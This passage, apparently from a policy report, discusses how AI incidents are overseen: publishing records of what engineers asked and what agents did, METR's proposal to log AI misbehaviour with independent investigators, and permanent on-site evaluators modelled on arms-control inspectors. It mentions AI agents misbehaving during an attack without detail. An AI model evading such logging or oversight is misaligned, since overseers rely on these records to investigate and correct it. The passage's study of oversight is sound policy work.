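Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publication would help victims but could reveal trade secrets and methods of attack. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents of AI misbehaviour and that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones. This would let some outsiders see the details without making them public.

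### Evaluators who stay on site

METR's investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack and had to negotiate access first. Evaluators who worked permanently inside a company could see an alarm at the same time as its security team, and could make sure nobody wiped a machine before it was copied.

Arms control offers a precedent for keeping inspectors permanently on site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans were there to watch what left through the gate. Evaluators inside an AI company would see far more, including the names and security weaknesses that the staged arrangement keeps from the verifier at first. A domestic regulator might be able to place people there under a duty of confidentiality, but an operator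 would be very unlikely to accept a rival state's staff in its security team.

Permanent evaluators would also need protection from the company's influence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An evaluator who understood the logs well enough to challenge the company could probably earn several times as much by working there.
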